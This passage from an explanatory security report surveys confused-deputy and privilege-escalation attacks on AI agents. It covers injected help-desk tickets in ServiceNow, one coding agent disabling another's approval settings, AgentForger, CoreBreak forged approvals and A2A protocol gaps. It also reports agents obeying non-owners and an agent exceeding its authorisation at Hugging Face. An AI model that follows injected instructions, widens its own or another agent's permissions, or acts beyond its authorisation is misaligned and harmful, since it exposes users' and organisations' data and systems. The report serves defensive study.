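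The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources. The user's authority was intended for writing the debugging output, and the compiler's own licence was intended for writing the statistics. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which of the two it was using, so its licence also covered a request from a user who had no right to change the billing file.

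None of the obvious repairs worked. The programmers couldn't block the compiler from writing to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. They couldn't block it from writing to its own directory either, since someone with legitimate access might want output in it. A check for the billing file's name would have missed the other sensitive files. The code was correct when they wrote it and became unsafe only when Tymshare added the licence.

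Tymshare then let programs specify which of their two authorities they were using. That would have protected the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer a system based on capabilities. In his sense, a capability identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Under such a system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file. In "capability escalation", the word more broadly means anything an agent can do.

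A program that acts for several parties therefore has to keep each party's authority separate. The expense assistant fails to do this when a stranger's text leads it to make a payment.

### What changes when the deputy is an agent

The attacker needed to misuse only one input to the compiler, the file name it took from the user. An agent takes requests in ordinary language, so an attacker can ask for anything its tools can do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has wide permission to change files. Someone outside the IT department asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

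That example is hypothetical, but researchers have seen agents obey the wrong people. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports on two weeks of tests in which twenty AI researchers worked with live agents that had email accounts, files and the ability to run commands. The failures included agents complying with people who weren't their owners.

With indirect injection, the attacker doesn't have to communicate with the agent directly. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models inherently confusable deputies in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but may never fully fix a language model, because it doesn't firmly separate instructions from data. He therefore recommends limiting what a misled model can do.

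One rule he finds attractive comes from an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person is allowed to do. Under this rule, the expense assistant would lose its right to make payments as soon as it read a stranger's invoice. This would prevent the fraud, but the assistant couldn't pay honest suppliers either unless a person or another program released the money.

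Unlike the compiler, which could only misuse its own licence, an agent without the right tool may look for another agent that has it and use that agent as a further deputy.

### A formal definition and five routes

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give a formal definition of escalation. They start from the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the rights its task requires. Let q be a user's request and T(q) the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it. An agent that takes an action τ has escalated its privileges if

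τ ∉ T(q)

which means that the action isn't in that set. Both tool calls and messages to other agents count as actions. Suppose an employee asks the expense assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for 1,000 kroner. The set contains reading the invoice, asking for the exchange rate and paying that amount to that supplier. A second payment to the same supplier would be an escalation, and so would a message asking the records agent for the employee's home address.

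An attack can also change only the details of an action. In one test, the owner of a smart home asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID. The agent called the right tools in the right order but gave access to the wrong person.

The definition covers more than unauthorised access. If the employee asks the assistant to pay one invoice and it also opens her old ones, that counts as escalation, even if she is entitled to read them all. But if a house guest tells the agent to unlock the owner's door, the formula taken literally doesn't count the unlocking, because the request requires it. Ji and colleagues do treat malicious users as attackers, but in their test they attached the guest's instruction to a harmless request from the owner, so there was a legitimate task to compare the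 action with.

T(q) is also hard to know in advance. Ji and colleagues assume an oracle that identifies exactly which actions the user's task needs. A reviewer can approximate the oracle after a run, but software that has to stop a harmful action in time needs a simpler rule. Ji and colleagues propose an access-control system to supply one.

An attack can cause escalation by five routes:

1. A malicious user puts the instruction in a request to the agent.
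2. A tool returns it, for example in the text of an email.
3. The agent finds it in a reference database where someone has planted it.
4. Another agent sends it in a message.
5. An unverified agent from an outside supplier uses its own tools for something the user didn't ask for.

Ji and colleagues use "confused deputy" only for messages between agents. In Hardy's sense, an agent misled by a stranger's email is also a confused deputy.

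Ji and colleagues demonstrated the attack between agents in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which every agent can see the others' messages. A user installs a web search agent from an outside source on a system that already has an agent for the door locks. The search agent has no access to the locks, but it has hidden standing instructions to ask the lock agent to open the front door whenever the user searches for something. The lock agent does so. A web page with a similar instruction can also mislead an honest search agent into making the request.

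The attack also worked on the standard version of AutoGen and on a framework in which agents message each other privately. Ji and colleagues present these as case studies, without success rates, because they knew of no large benchmark for confused deputies. They compare the problem to one on Android phones, where an app without location permission could get the phone's location through the settings app. Two apps could also collude, with one reading a password and the other sending it over the internet.

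The paper assumes that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them. This assumption doesn't cover the 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their scope without an attacker.

### One coding agent changes another's settings

Many programmers use two coding agents on the same project, perhaps to get a second opinion or to have one review the other's code. In September 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could use one agent to widen the other's permissions. His post *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, on his blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates this with GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

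Coding agents keep their settings in ordinary files, including which commands they may run without asking and which MCP servers they connect to. Rehberger had already shown that an injected instruction could get Copilot to turn off requests for approval by changing its own settings. Sensibly designed agents had since restricted changes to their own settings, according to Willison (2025), but one agent could still change another's.

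The attack starts with an indirect injection in something Copilot reads. Copilot follows the instruction and adds a malicious MCP server to Claude Code's settings. The next time the programmer uses Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings. Rehberger describes this as agents "freeing" each other.

Both agents use the programmer's authority throughout. Copilot may write files because the programmer lets it work on the project. Claude Code connects to the servers in its settings on the assumption that the programmer chose them. The attacker has no right to write files or choose servers, but the attacker's choice of server ends up stored as if it were the programmer's. The altered settings remain even if the programmer deletes the document that misled Copilot.

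The two agents never exchange a message, so a login between them or a check on message content wouldn't help. The second half of the attack also lies outside Ji and colleagues' model, which assumes that all tools come from a trusted supplier. Copilot's change to the settings would still count as an escalation, because no ordinary coding request requires it.

Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft's security team didn't consider the problem severe enough to fix immediately, though it might look into better protections. Embrace The Red gives no success rate, and the attack works only if the programmer uses both agents on the same files. The weakness isn't specific to these two products. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) describes separate experiments with the same technique and finds that it remains effective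 as agents get better at protecting their own settings.

### A help-desk ticket with instructions in it

The clearest case of one agent recruiting another involves ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to run their help desks. Agents in its AI product, Now Assist, can find each other and share a task without a developer linking them in advance. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an attack that exploits this feature. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's chief of security research at the time, had discovered the attack earlier that year.

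Costello set up two of Now Assist's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One categorised help-desk tickets by reading and summarising them. The other could read, create and change records, including tickets. He also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

As that user, he submitted a ticket whose description instructed any agent that read it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it followed the instructions and the system brought in the second agent. The second agent copied the confidential text into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

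AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. One user stores the text in a record, and it takes effect when an agent working for someone else later reads it. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

The table traces the authority behind each step:

| Step | What led to it | Authority used |
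|---|---|---|
| The ordinary user submits the ticket | The user's own decision | The user's right to submit tickets |
| The first agent reads the ticket | The administrator's request | The administrator's |
| The system passes work to the second agent | The text in the ticket | The administrator's |
| The second agent reads the confidential ticket and copies its contents | The text in the ticket | The administrator's |
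| The ordinary user reads the copy | The user's own decision | The user's right to read their own tickets |

The second agent could do more than the first only because it had more tools. Both ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, as is normal in Now Assist. The ordinary user's authority covered only the first and last steps. In between, the agents followed the user's text using the administrator's rights.

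An access check on the second agent wouldn't have revealed this. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that the system checks each component in a chain against the identity under which the previous one ran. At the second agent, it would therefore have checked whether an administrator may use that agent, which administrators were allowed to do.

The case also differs from the compiler's because the compiler wrongly used its own licence for the person running it, whereas Costello's agents had only the administrator's rights and wrongly used them for someone who had merely written a ticket. Tymshare let the compiler choose between its own authority and that of the person running it, but the same choice would not have helped these agents. Hardy mentions a companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which a program misuses the authority of the person who runs it.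 The ServiceNow attack has features of both problems, although neither agent was malicious.

### The three default settings

Three defaults allowed the first agent to reach the second:

- The language model supported agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find each other. Customers could choose between two models, and both supported it.
- The system automatically put agents into the same team if a customer made them available through the same chat assistant. Agents can only call on others in their team.
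- The system marked every agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

AppOmni says customers often didn't realise their agents shared a team, and that most users and even administrators didn't know about the components that matched agents to tasks. A customer who installed one agent to read tickets and another to edit records might reasonably have thought they were separate.

The attack also required the agents' tools to run without supervision. In supervised mode, a person reviews each action before it happens, so the administrator could have noticed that categorising a ticket now involved copying a different one. Another setting can force tools to run unsupervised even if the customer chose supervision, but it is off by default.

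AppOmni recommends supervising tools that change records or send email, and putting agents with different jobs on separate teams. With separate teams, an injected instruction could still mislead the first agent, but that agent couldn't pass the work to one that edits records.

The experiment shows that the attack is possible on the real product with its standard agents, but AppOmni reports no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would work. The company also had a commercial reason to publish, as on 19 November AppOmni (2025) announced a product that detects and blocks such attacks on ServiceNow's agents. The AI Agent Index lists the work as risk research rather than an incident, and the published accounts describe no real victims.

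### A flaw, a configuration error or a design choice

ServiceNow told AppOmni that it had intended the system to behave this way, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" and followed from the default options, which he found alarming.

There is a reasonable case for running an agent with the rights of whoever starts it by default, because an ordinary user then can't gain extra rights by starting a powerful agent. But this default leaves a privileged user exposed to whatever their agent reads. ServiceNow customers can also give an agent a fixed identity with its own rights. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, explains that such an agent can complete a task even when the person who starts it has lower privileges. This is useful, but it puts the agent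 in the same position as the compiler, and an attacker wouldn't have to wait for an administrator to use it.

Calling the problem a configuration error is less convincing, because ServiceNow chose the default settings, and a customer who leaves a default unchanged has made no decision about it. Customers could still have prevented the attack by changing their settings, and ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* describes how they can choose where each agent is discoverable.

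It is also hard to call the result correct behaviour. The access rules barred the ordinary user from reading the confidential ticket, but the user read it. Every component may have worked as ServiceNow intended, but so did Tymshare's compiler and operating system. "Design flaw" is probably the fairest description, because the weakness came from combining features that each made sense separately.

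Besides changing its documentation, ServiceNow added a required setting in December 2025 that limits which of a user's roles an agent can take on, according to Chen, a ServiceNow employee. Chen doesn't connect the change with the attack, but the current documentation says the setting is meant for cases where highly privileged users start agents that shouldn't have high privileges, which fits Costello's administrator well.

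The setting's effect depends on the roles a customer leaves in place. An agent that edits records needs some access to them, and if that includes confidential tickets, an attacker can still misuse it through an injected instruction. New installations of ServiceNow's software also block access to any agent until the customer sets access rules for it, while customers who upgrade have to turn this restriction on themselves. The restriction wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the administrator was allowed to use both agents.

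Whether ServiceNow treats a flaw as a vulnerability affects who has to act. The company treated a different flaw in its agents, which CyberScoop reported on, as a vulnerability and patched it. For the attack through the ticket, customers have to find the relevant settings themselves and decide how far their agents should be able to call on one another.

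## 2026: gaps in the agent protocol and flaws in shipped products

Most of the attacks published before 2026 worked because a model treated something it read as true. Many of those published in 2026 depend less on the model's judgement. Some exploit gaps in the A2A standard, and others mistakes in products from ServiceNow, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Vercel.

### The A2A specification as a state machine

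In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues analysed the text of A2A version 1.0 instead of software built on it, because a test of one product can show that its developers made a mistake, but not whether the standard gave them the right rules. They turned the text into a finite-state machine, which lists the states an interaction can be in and the events that move it from one state to another (transitions). For example, a task that is "working" moves to a different state when the remote agent asks for more input.

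Language models from Anthropic did most of the conversion, and people checked the results between stages. The language models first broke the specification into 929 short formal statements and compared each with the original wording. Of these, 283 described states or transitions. The rough model built from those 283 had 245 transitions, many of them duplicates, and the final version has 37 states and 76 transitions. One complete run, including the search for flaws, cost about $41.

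The researchers then searched the model for ways to do harm without breaking a rule. They define a protocol vulnerability as three things that occur together:

V = (π, ρ, φ)

Here π is a sequence of steps that the protocol permits, ρ is a security goal that the sequence violates, and φ is the missing rule or mechanism that would have prevented the violation. The specification itself must state this goal.

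They also assumed that every party follows every requirement and recommendation and turns on every optional safeguard, such as signed agent cards. Even the attacker is a properly logged-in participant who obeys the rules. This makes the findings harder to dismiss as the result of a careless developer leaving signatures off.

Five searches produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand and found one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules already prevented. That left 11 genuine findings out of 15 distinct candidates, a precision of 73.3%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws found. This score implies a recall of 100%, but only among the candidates that the searches produced, so the method may have missed other gaps in A2A.

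For comparison, the researchers gave one of the same models only the specification and asked it for attacks. It proposed nine, and none passed the checks.

The eleven findings cover most of an interaction:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Unverified skill claims; a gap in how clients decide which signing keys to trust |
| Starting a task | Entry into another client's context |
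| Carrying out the task | Updates that continue after access ends; weak protection for results sent in pieces; conflicts when several parties use a task at once; unverified addresses for notifications |
| Waiting for the client | Authorisation that grows too broad; loss of the original user's identity; agents that wait for each other in a circle; no time limit on waiting |

The last two could only stall work, while the others could also expose or corrupt data. Lotfi and colleagues have not yet reproduced the findings on running A2A agents. They wrote mathematical models for the three they explain in detail. The models include A2A's existing protections, and software found a sequence of steps in each that broke the security goal.

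### Three of the gaps

The simplest gap is that an agent can advertise a skill it lacks, as LevelBlue's rogue agent did. Lotfi and colleagues add that such an agent can return an invented result without causing a protocol error, because A2A cannot distinguish real work from a fabrication. In a longer chain, the next agent may build on the invented result.

A client can try to enter another client's context. Suppose the rate agent serves both the expense assistant and a competitor's client. The assistant has had several exchanges with the rate agent under one context identifier, and the rate agent has stored them. The competitor's client logs in under its own name and requests a new task, but attaches the assistant's context identifier.

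The specification allows clients to start a new task in an existing context. It requires servers to check who may use a task but not who may use a context, and a context includes no record of who created it. The rate agent can therefore accept the request and use the assistant's earlier exchanges to answer it, which may reveal what the company has been paying for. The competitor's messages also stay in the context and can influence the next answer the assistant receives.

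The competitor has to know a valid context identifier, so using long, random identifiers would make the attack much harder. A careful operator can also add the missing check without waiting for the standard to change, but an operator could follow every rule in the standard and still leave it out.

The third gap appears when agents delegate in a chain. An employee gives the expense assistant a job, the assistant asks the rate agent for help, and the rate agent asks a bank's archive for old rates. The archive needs a login, so it returns an A2A authorisation request, which passes back through the rate agent and the assistant to the employee. The protocol doesn't show her which agent made the request or how many agents it has passed through, so it seems to come from her own company's assistant.

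If she supplies the credential and it passes back down the chain, a hostile rate agent can keep it and use it again. The specification recommends sending a credential directly to the agent that needs it, but here neither the employee nor the assistant knows which agent that is. The bank can't see that the request began with an employee of this company.

Lotfi and colleagues consider the shared context and the lost identity their most severe findings. They reported both to the A2A project, whose steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

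### What counts as a flaw in A2A

In 2025, Unit 42 said its attack on the financial assistant did not reveal a vulnerability in A2A. Lotfi and colleagues report eleven vulnerabilities in the protocol. The two findings are compatible because the groups applied different tests.

Unit 42's attack relied on the client's trust in its remote agent, not on a fault in the protocol. Lotfi and colleagues looked for security goals that the specification states without giving the rules needed to meet them. None of their eleven findings concerns a remote agent that asks for more than its task requires, and no simple rule could prevent that. A server can, however, easily enforce a rule that only a context's creator, or someone the creator has approved, may use the context.

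The A2A working group could object to the stricter test because the standard deliberately leaves authorisation to each operator, which could include deciding who may enter a context. Admitting strangers would then be a bug in the product rather than a flaw in the standard. Lotfi and colleagues anticipated this and decided that a vague instruction to implementers doesn't count as a deliberate exclusion. Their position seems more practical for a standard meant to connect companies that don't know each other, because a client can't tell whether a remote agent's operator noticed the gap.

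The session flaw that JFrog found was different because one product broke a rule that MCP already had about session identifiers. The product flaws of 2026 are closer to that case, since most came from one company's decisions about its own software.

### ServiceNow's shared secret

ServiceNow's customers can let employees use its chatbot, Virtual Agent, from other programs such as Slack. The other program logs in with its own secret, and ServiceNow then links the person typing to an employee account. ServiceNow later extended this channel to outside AI agents. Aaron Costello, who also discovered the help-desk ticket attack, found two mistakes in the extension. AppOmni published the findings in January 2026.

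ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret and linked accounts by email address alone. Anyone who knew the secret could enter an administrator's email address and talk to the system as that administrator, without a password or a second login step.

By itself, this flaw had limited uses. AppOmni thought an attacker could at best send help-desk staff a fraudulent request, and any reply would go to an address the attacker didn't control. The AI agents behind the chatbot made the flaw much more serious. Costello found an internal route that could run any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to use, even if the customer had never offered that agent in a chat. One of the standard agents could create records in any table. In the demonstration, that agent created a user account and gave it the administrator role.

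The agent asked for confirmation before it acted. The attacker couldn't see the question but could predict roughly when it would come, and sent an approval in the administrator's name. Human supervision might have exposed the help-desk ticket attack, but it gave no protection here because the attacker sent both the request and the approval under the same false identity.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. An attacker could exploit it without an account or a mistake by a victim. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts a week later. ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the agent used in the demonstration. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update.

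AppOmni warns that customers may have made the same choices in their own integrations, which the update doesn't change. The company has a commercial interest in such warnings, but sharing one secret across all customers would be a serious mistake in any software.

### AgentForger

OpenAI's Workspace Agents let an employee build an agent by describing it in a chat. The agent can run on a schedule and use services the employee has already connected to ChatGPT, such as Outlook and Slack. In June 2026, Zenity Labs found that a link to the agent-building page could contain the opening instructions, which ran as soon as the page loaded. If an employee clicked such a link, the software treated the link author's instructions as the employee's own.

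Zenity calls the flaw AgentForger. It resembles cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a link makes a logged-in browser do something its user didn't intend. That attack usually forges a single request, such as a password change, while an attack using AgentForger created an agent that kept working after the employee closed the page.

In the demonstration, the new agent checked the employee's inbox every five minutes for the attacker's orders and emailed back the results. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that, acting on these orders, the agent mapped the organisation, found a database password in Slack, and sent colleagues a link to a false login page from the employee's own Teams account.

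Actions such as sending email normally needed the employee's approval. But approval was one of the agent's settings, which the instructions in the link could change. The builder turned approval off before the agent first ran. The preview also ran the agent on the employee's real accounts, so it was not a safeguard.

The attack required an employee who was logged in, could use Workspace Agents, had connected at least one service and clicked the link. Zenity, which found the flaw, rates it critical in its 23 July announcement, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). Zenity had reported the flaw on 4 June. According to The Decoder, OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions.

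AgentForger doesn't involve one agent posing as another, so a login check between agents would have found nothing wrong with it.

### CoreBreak

To use a tool, an agent's model produces a tool call, a structured instruction that names the tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries it out. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of the company Stealth, described products in which that software didn't check where a tool call came from. They call this pattern CoreBreak. According to The Hacker News (2026), data in the form of a tool call was enough to make the software act, and on several of the attack paths the model never ran.

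An attacker could defraud the expense assistant in this way by forging a record of its model's decision to pay, without having to convince the model that an invoice was genuine. The developers' standing instructions and any filters on the model's input wouldn't stop the attack, since they only work when the model runs.

The flaws differed considerably between the three companies:

| | AWS | Google | Vercel |
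|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents | Agent Development Kit for Python | Two packages for running coding agents |
| What the software accepted | A tool call that the caller had written | A forged human approval | A request from any process that had an approved file path in its command line |
| What the attacker needed | A login to the service | A way to add or change events in the session history | Code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox, and a session with access to outside tools |
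| Severity out of 10 | 8.6 (CVE-2026-18830) | 9.3 (CVE-2026-18236) | 6.3 each (CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651) |
| Fix | AWS now rejects such calls, since 31 July | Version 2.5.0, 16 July | New versions of both packages, 10 July |

A sandbox is a closed area where an agent can run code without reaching the rest of the computer. In Vercel's case, a malicious software package inside the sandbox could use tools outside it, for instance to look up passwords. In all three cases, the possible damage depended on the agent's tools, and an attacker would have gained little from an agent with no sensitive ones.

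Google's flaw is the closest to session smuggling by an outsider, because the attacker adds a false event to an existing session. A developer can require a person's approval for a tool, and the software then holds the call until the approval arrives. The software did not check whether the approval matched the original call, so a forged approval could release a different action. The same update fixed a related flaw in an optional feature that let tool calls in a user's message run directly.

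AWS's fix covers only the service it runs. According to Ingber and Ivgi, that service is built on the open-source project Strands. The Hacker News found a similar shortcut still in the Strands code on 5 August. In April someone had proposed removing it, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. AWS told the researchers that this part of security is the customer's responsibility, and it changed the documentation instead of the code.

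The documentation now states that an agent will run a tool call if the call is the latest message in the history, and advises developers not to let callers write that history. An application that follows this advice should be safe. ServiceNow had responded similarly to the help-desk ticket attack.

AI systems have also begun to find such flaws. In June, Vercel fixed a flaw that let clients forge approvals, and credited Anthropic's security team and its AI model, Claude, with finding it.

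### Workflow identity hijacking

In September the security company Noma described an attack that needs no forged data. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* gives the example of a company that lets an AI workflow answer messages sent to a public address, such as a support inbox. A stranger asks for information from the finance director's latest email. The workflow has access to that email, so it sends the stranger the information.

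The workflow performs a valid task for someone who isn't authorized to request it, because it runs with the access of the developer who built it and the software doesn't check whether the sender has the same rights. This is almost the same as Hardy's original confused deputy, with the developer's access in place of the compiler's licence.

Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's research, distinguishes workflow identity hijacking from prompt injection, which changes how a model follows its instructions. Workflow identity hijacking leaves the instructions alone and exploits "whose authority the workflow uses". The distinction is useful, although some attacks would probably involve both. For example, if the developer had told the model to answer only questions about products, a stranger who wanted the director's email would first have to get around that instruction.

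Levi found the problem in Google Workflows. Noma says Google acknowledged the report and confirmed a fix, but IT Brew doesn't describe the fix or give a severity score. Levi advises companies to make the workflow check the sender's domain first and drop messages from outside. That would stop the stranger in the example, but not a junior employee with no right to read the director's mail. He also recommends a separate authorisation check between the model's output and any sensitive action, which could stop both.

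### Protocol pivoting

Many companies run MCP and A2A side by side, but the designers of each standard made their own assumptions about whom to trust. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, describes attacks that enter through one protocol and use the trust between the two to reach something available only through the other. It gives three scenarios. In the first, an attacker who has entered through MCP gains further rights because A2A agents trust the agent that passes on the task. In the second, a false A2A agent gains access to MCP tools. The third is a chain of prompt injections in which text from one protocol affects an agent's behaviour in the other.

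The idea received wider attention in October, when news sites reported that Mohiuddin had found weaknesses in systems at several large organisations. A French account, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, names six: Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. It later refers to five, so the exact number is unclear.

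It describes two flaws. The one at Rapid7 scored only 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. The other, in a Google tool that connects agents to databases, scored 8. An attacker could write an input that made the tool follow a redirect to an address inside the company's network. The tool didn't check where the redirect led, so the attacker could use it to send requests to that address. Google's fix restricts the addresses the tool can contact.

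Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, considers this a form of prompt injection rather than a new class of attack, according to the Russian account *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

His objection fits Mohiuddin's third scenario well. Lee and Tiwari had shown in 2024 that injected text could pass from agent to agent, and changing protocols along the way doesn't alter how the text affects a model. His objection fits the Google flaw less well. An injected instruction might deliver the harmful input, but the flaw was that the tool followed an unsafe redirect. This is known as server-side request forgery and has a well-known remedy. The scenario with a false agent depends on impersonation.

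The name may still help developers notice that nobody is checking the handover between two standards. But the October reports are weak evidence for a distinct class of attack. For the Google flaw, they describe one tool contacting the wrong address, but not an instruction passing from MCP into A2A and leading to a harmful action.

### Mistakes in the software around the model

In the ServiceNow, AgentForger, CoreBreak and workflow cases, the mistakes were in the software that determined who sent a request, whose access applied and which actions to carry out. The model either received the request as if it came from someone entitled to make it, or didn't run at all, so the attacker didn't have to persuade it to ignore its developers. These systems would have been exposed even with a model that resisted every prompt injection.

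Security engineers have known about most of these mistakes for decades. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* found more of them in a review of about 300 official MCP servers. Servers for three widely used database products had faults such as missing login checks and database commands built from unchecked input, and one was rated 10, the maximum severity. MCP leaves developers to decide how a server logs in to its database and what rights it has there, so different teams can make different mistakes.

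Ordinary software mistakes are usually easier to fix than a model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads. ServiceNow fixed its flaw in a week and OpenAI in four days, and a server that has been fixed to reject forged tool calls will reject them every time. But agents also made these mistakes more damaging, both at ServiceNow and in AgentForger.

Faults in ordinary software are easier to count because vendors give severity scores to faults they can locate and repair. A list of numbered vulnerabilities would leave out Unit 42's demonstrations and the help-desk ticket attack, which involved no single defect of that kind. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from such a list that most of the danger lies in ordinary software.

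### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers brought these product flaws to public attention. ServiceNow told CyberScoop that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited its flaw before the fix, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in January 2026. For CoreBreak, The Hacker News found that the companies didn't say in their notices whether anyone had exploited the flaws. The published accounts of AgentForger describe Zenity's own tests.

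The evidence of real attempts is better for poisoned tools. OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Among the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, while 16% ran code when installed or loaded. Among the suspicious agent skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads), 44% contained instructions to send data out.

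These are shares of the components that OX flagged, so they don't show how common poisoned tools are overall. They also don't show that an agent used one and lost data. But someone published the components where other people's agents could load them, which goes further than a laboratory test.

OX also found that 82% of the components were malicious in the first version it saw. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a well-known demonstration by Invariant Labs in April 2025 that worked differently. An MCP server first offered a harmless tool, then changed the tool's description to make the user's assistant send WhatsApp messages to the attacker. A company that only watched for such changes would miss most of the components OX found.

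SmarterArticles also cites a report from the security company Check Point, which detected about five times as many indirect prompt injections in May 2026 as in March. These injections approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. The report counts detections rather than successful attacks, and the increase could partly reflect better detection or more testing by researchers. The figure also doesn't separate attacks on a single agent from attacks that pass between agents.

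One serious intrusion in 2026 involved agents but doesn't clearly belong to any of the three classes. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported that an AI agent system had entered its production systems through a manipulated dataset and carried out more than 17,000 actions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then acknowledged that its own model had broken in during a test. The agents exceeded what anyone had authorised, but the account doesn't describe an outsider directing them or one agent deceiving another.

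The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that criminals aren't using attacks between agents. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) points out that every agent involved may be working as designed, which leaves no obvious sign of an attack. If someone had used the ServiceNow flaw before October 2025, the records could have shown an administrator asking an agent to create an account and then approving the request.

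## Why earlier test suites miss these attacks, and what newer ones measure

Most of the evidence on attacks between agents comes from demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often it does. Measuring the success rate requires a test suite, a fixed set of cases that anyone can run on any model. The best-known suites date from 2024 and have one agent and one user, yet researchers still use them to judge defences for larger systems. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes a way to limit the authority one agent passes to another, but the paper's main results come from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which don't test agents passing authority to each other.

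### The three attacks as 2024 test cases

An AgentDojo test case consists of a user's task, a place in a tool's output for the attacker's text, an attacker's goal, and code that checks the result. Some attacks on the expense assistant fit this form better than others.

For impersonation, the user's task could be to pay an invoice in kroner. A registry search would return two agent cards, one from the data firm and one from an impostor, and the attacker's goal would be to receive the assistant's request. This could measure whether a boastful description sways the model, but not whether the assistant verifies identity, because the tools in these suites are functions the testers wrote, with no domain name, certificate, signing key or login. An assistant that rejected the impostor for using the wrong key would get the same score as one that picked the right card by luck. A proper test needs at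 least two remote agents with real credentials, and it should also count how often the client rejects the genuine one.

Session smuggling is harder to add to these suites because testers write the attacker's text before the run. They can write the rate agent's first question, about what the invoice is for, but a good second question depends on the answer. With a fixed list, the rate agent would keep asking about the assistant's tools after the assistant had described them. The suites lack a peer that reads each reply and adapts over several turns. To add one, testers have to choose which model plays the peer, how many turns it gets, and what the client remembers between tasks. The score then depends on the attacker's model as well as the defender's.

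Of the three classes, capability escalation fits the earlier test suites best. A doctored invoice that leads the assistant to pay a fraudster is an ordinary 2024 test case, and the check can treat any payment to the fraudster as unauthorised because no honest user would ask for one. Such a check fails for the help-desk attack on ServiceNow, in which an agent copied a confidential ticket into an ordinary user's ticket. An administrator might have a good reason to make the same copy, and the tickets would look identical afterwards. To distinguish the attack from legitimate use, a test needs a record of whose request led to each action and whose rights the agent used. The 2024 suites have little need for such a record because they have a single user and fixed permissions.

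### One attempt and twenty turns

A score for single attempts can also understate the risk in a long session. Suppose each message from a hostile rate agent has a probability p of getting the assistant to reveal something it shouldn't, and that each turn is independent of the others. The probability of at least one success in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker makes one independent attempt per turn, an agent that fails 2% of the time in a one-attempt test would fail at least once in about 33% of 20-turn sessions (1 − 0.98²⁰) and about 64% of 50-turn sessions.

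Real turns aren't independent, so an estimate that assumes they are could be too high or too low. If the assistant always gives in on a few kinds of request and never on the rest, asking again adds little to the attacker's chance of success. CAISI saw this pattern when it repeated each of its attacks 25 times. But a hostile peer learns from each answer, and the assistant reads each new question after a friendly conversation, so later turns might succeed more often than early ones.

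Testers would have to run whole sessions to find out which effect is larger. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey that compares 11 security benchmarks, describes one, AgentLAB, that targets adaptive attacks over long series of actions. By that description, AgentLAB tests exchanges between an agent and its environment, not between two agents.

### Leaks that leave the final state unchanged

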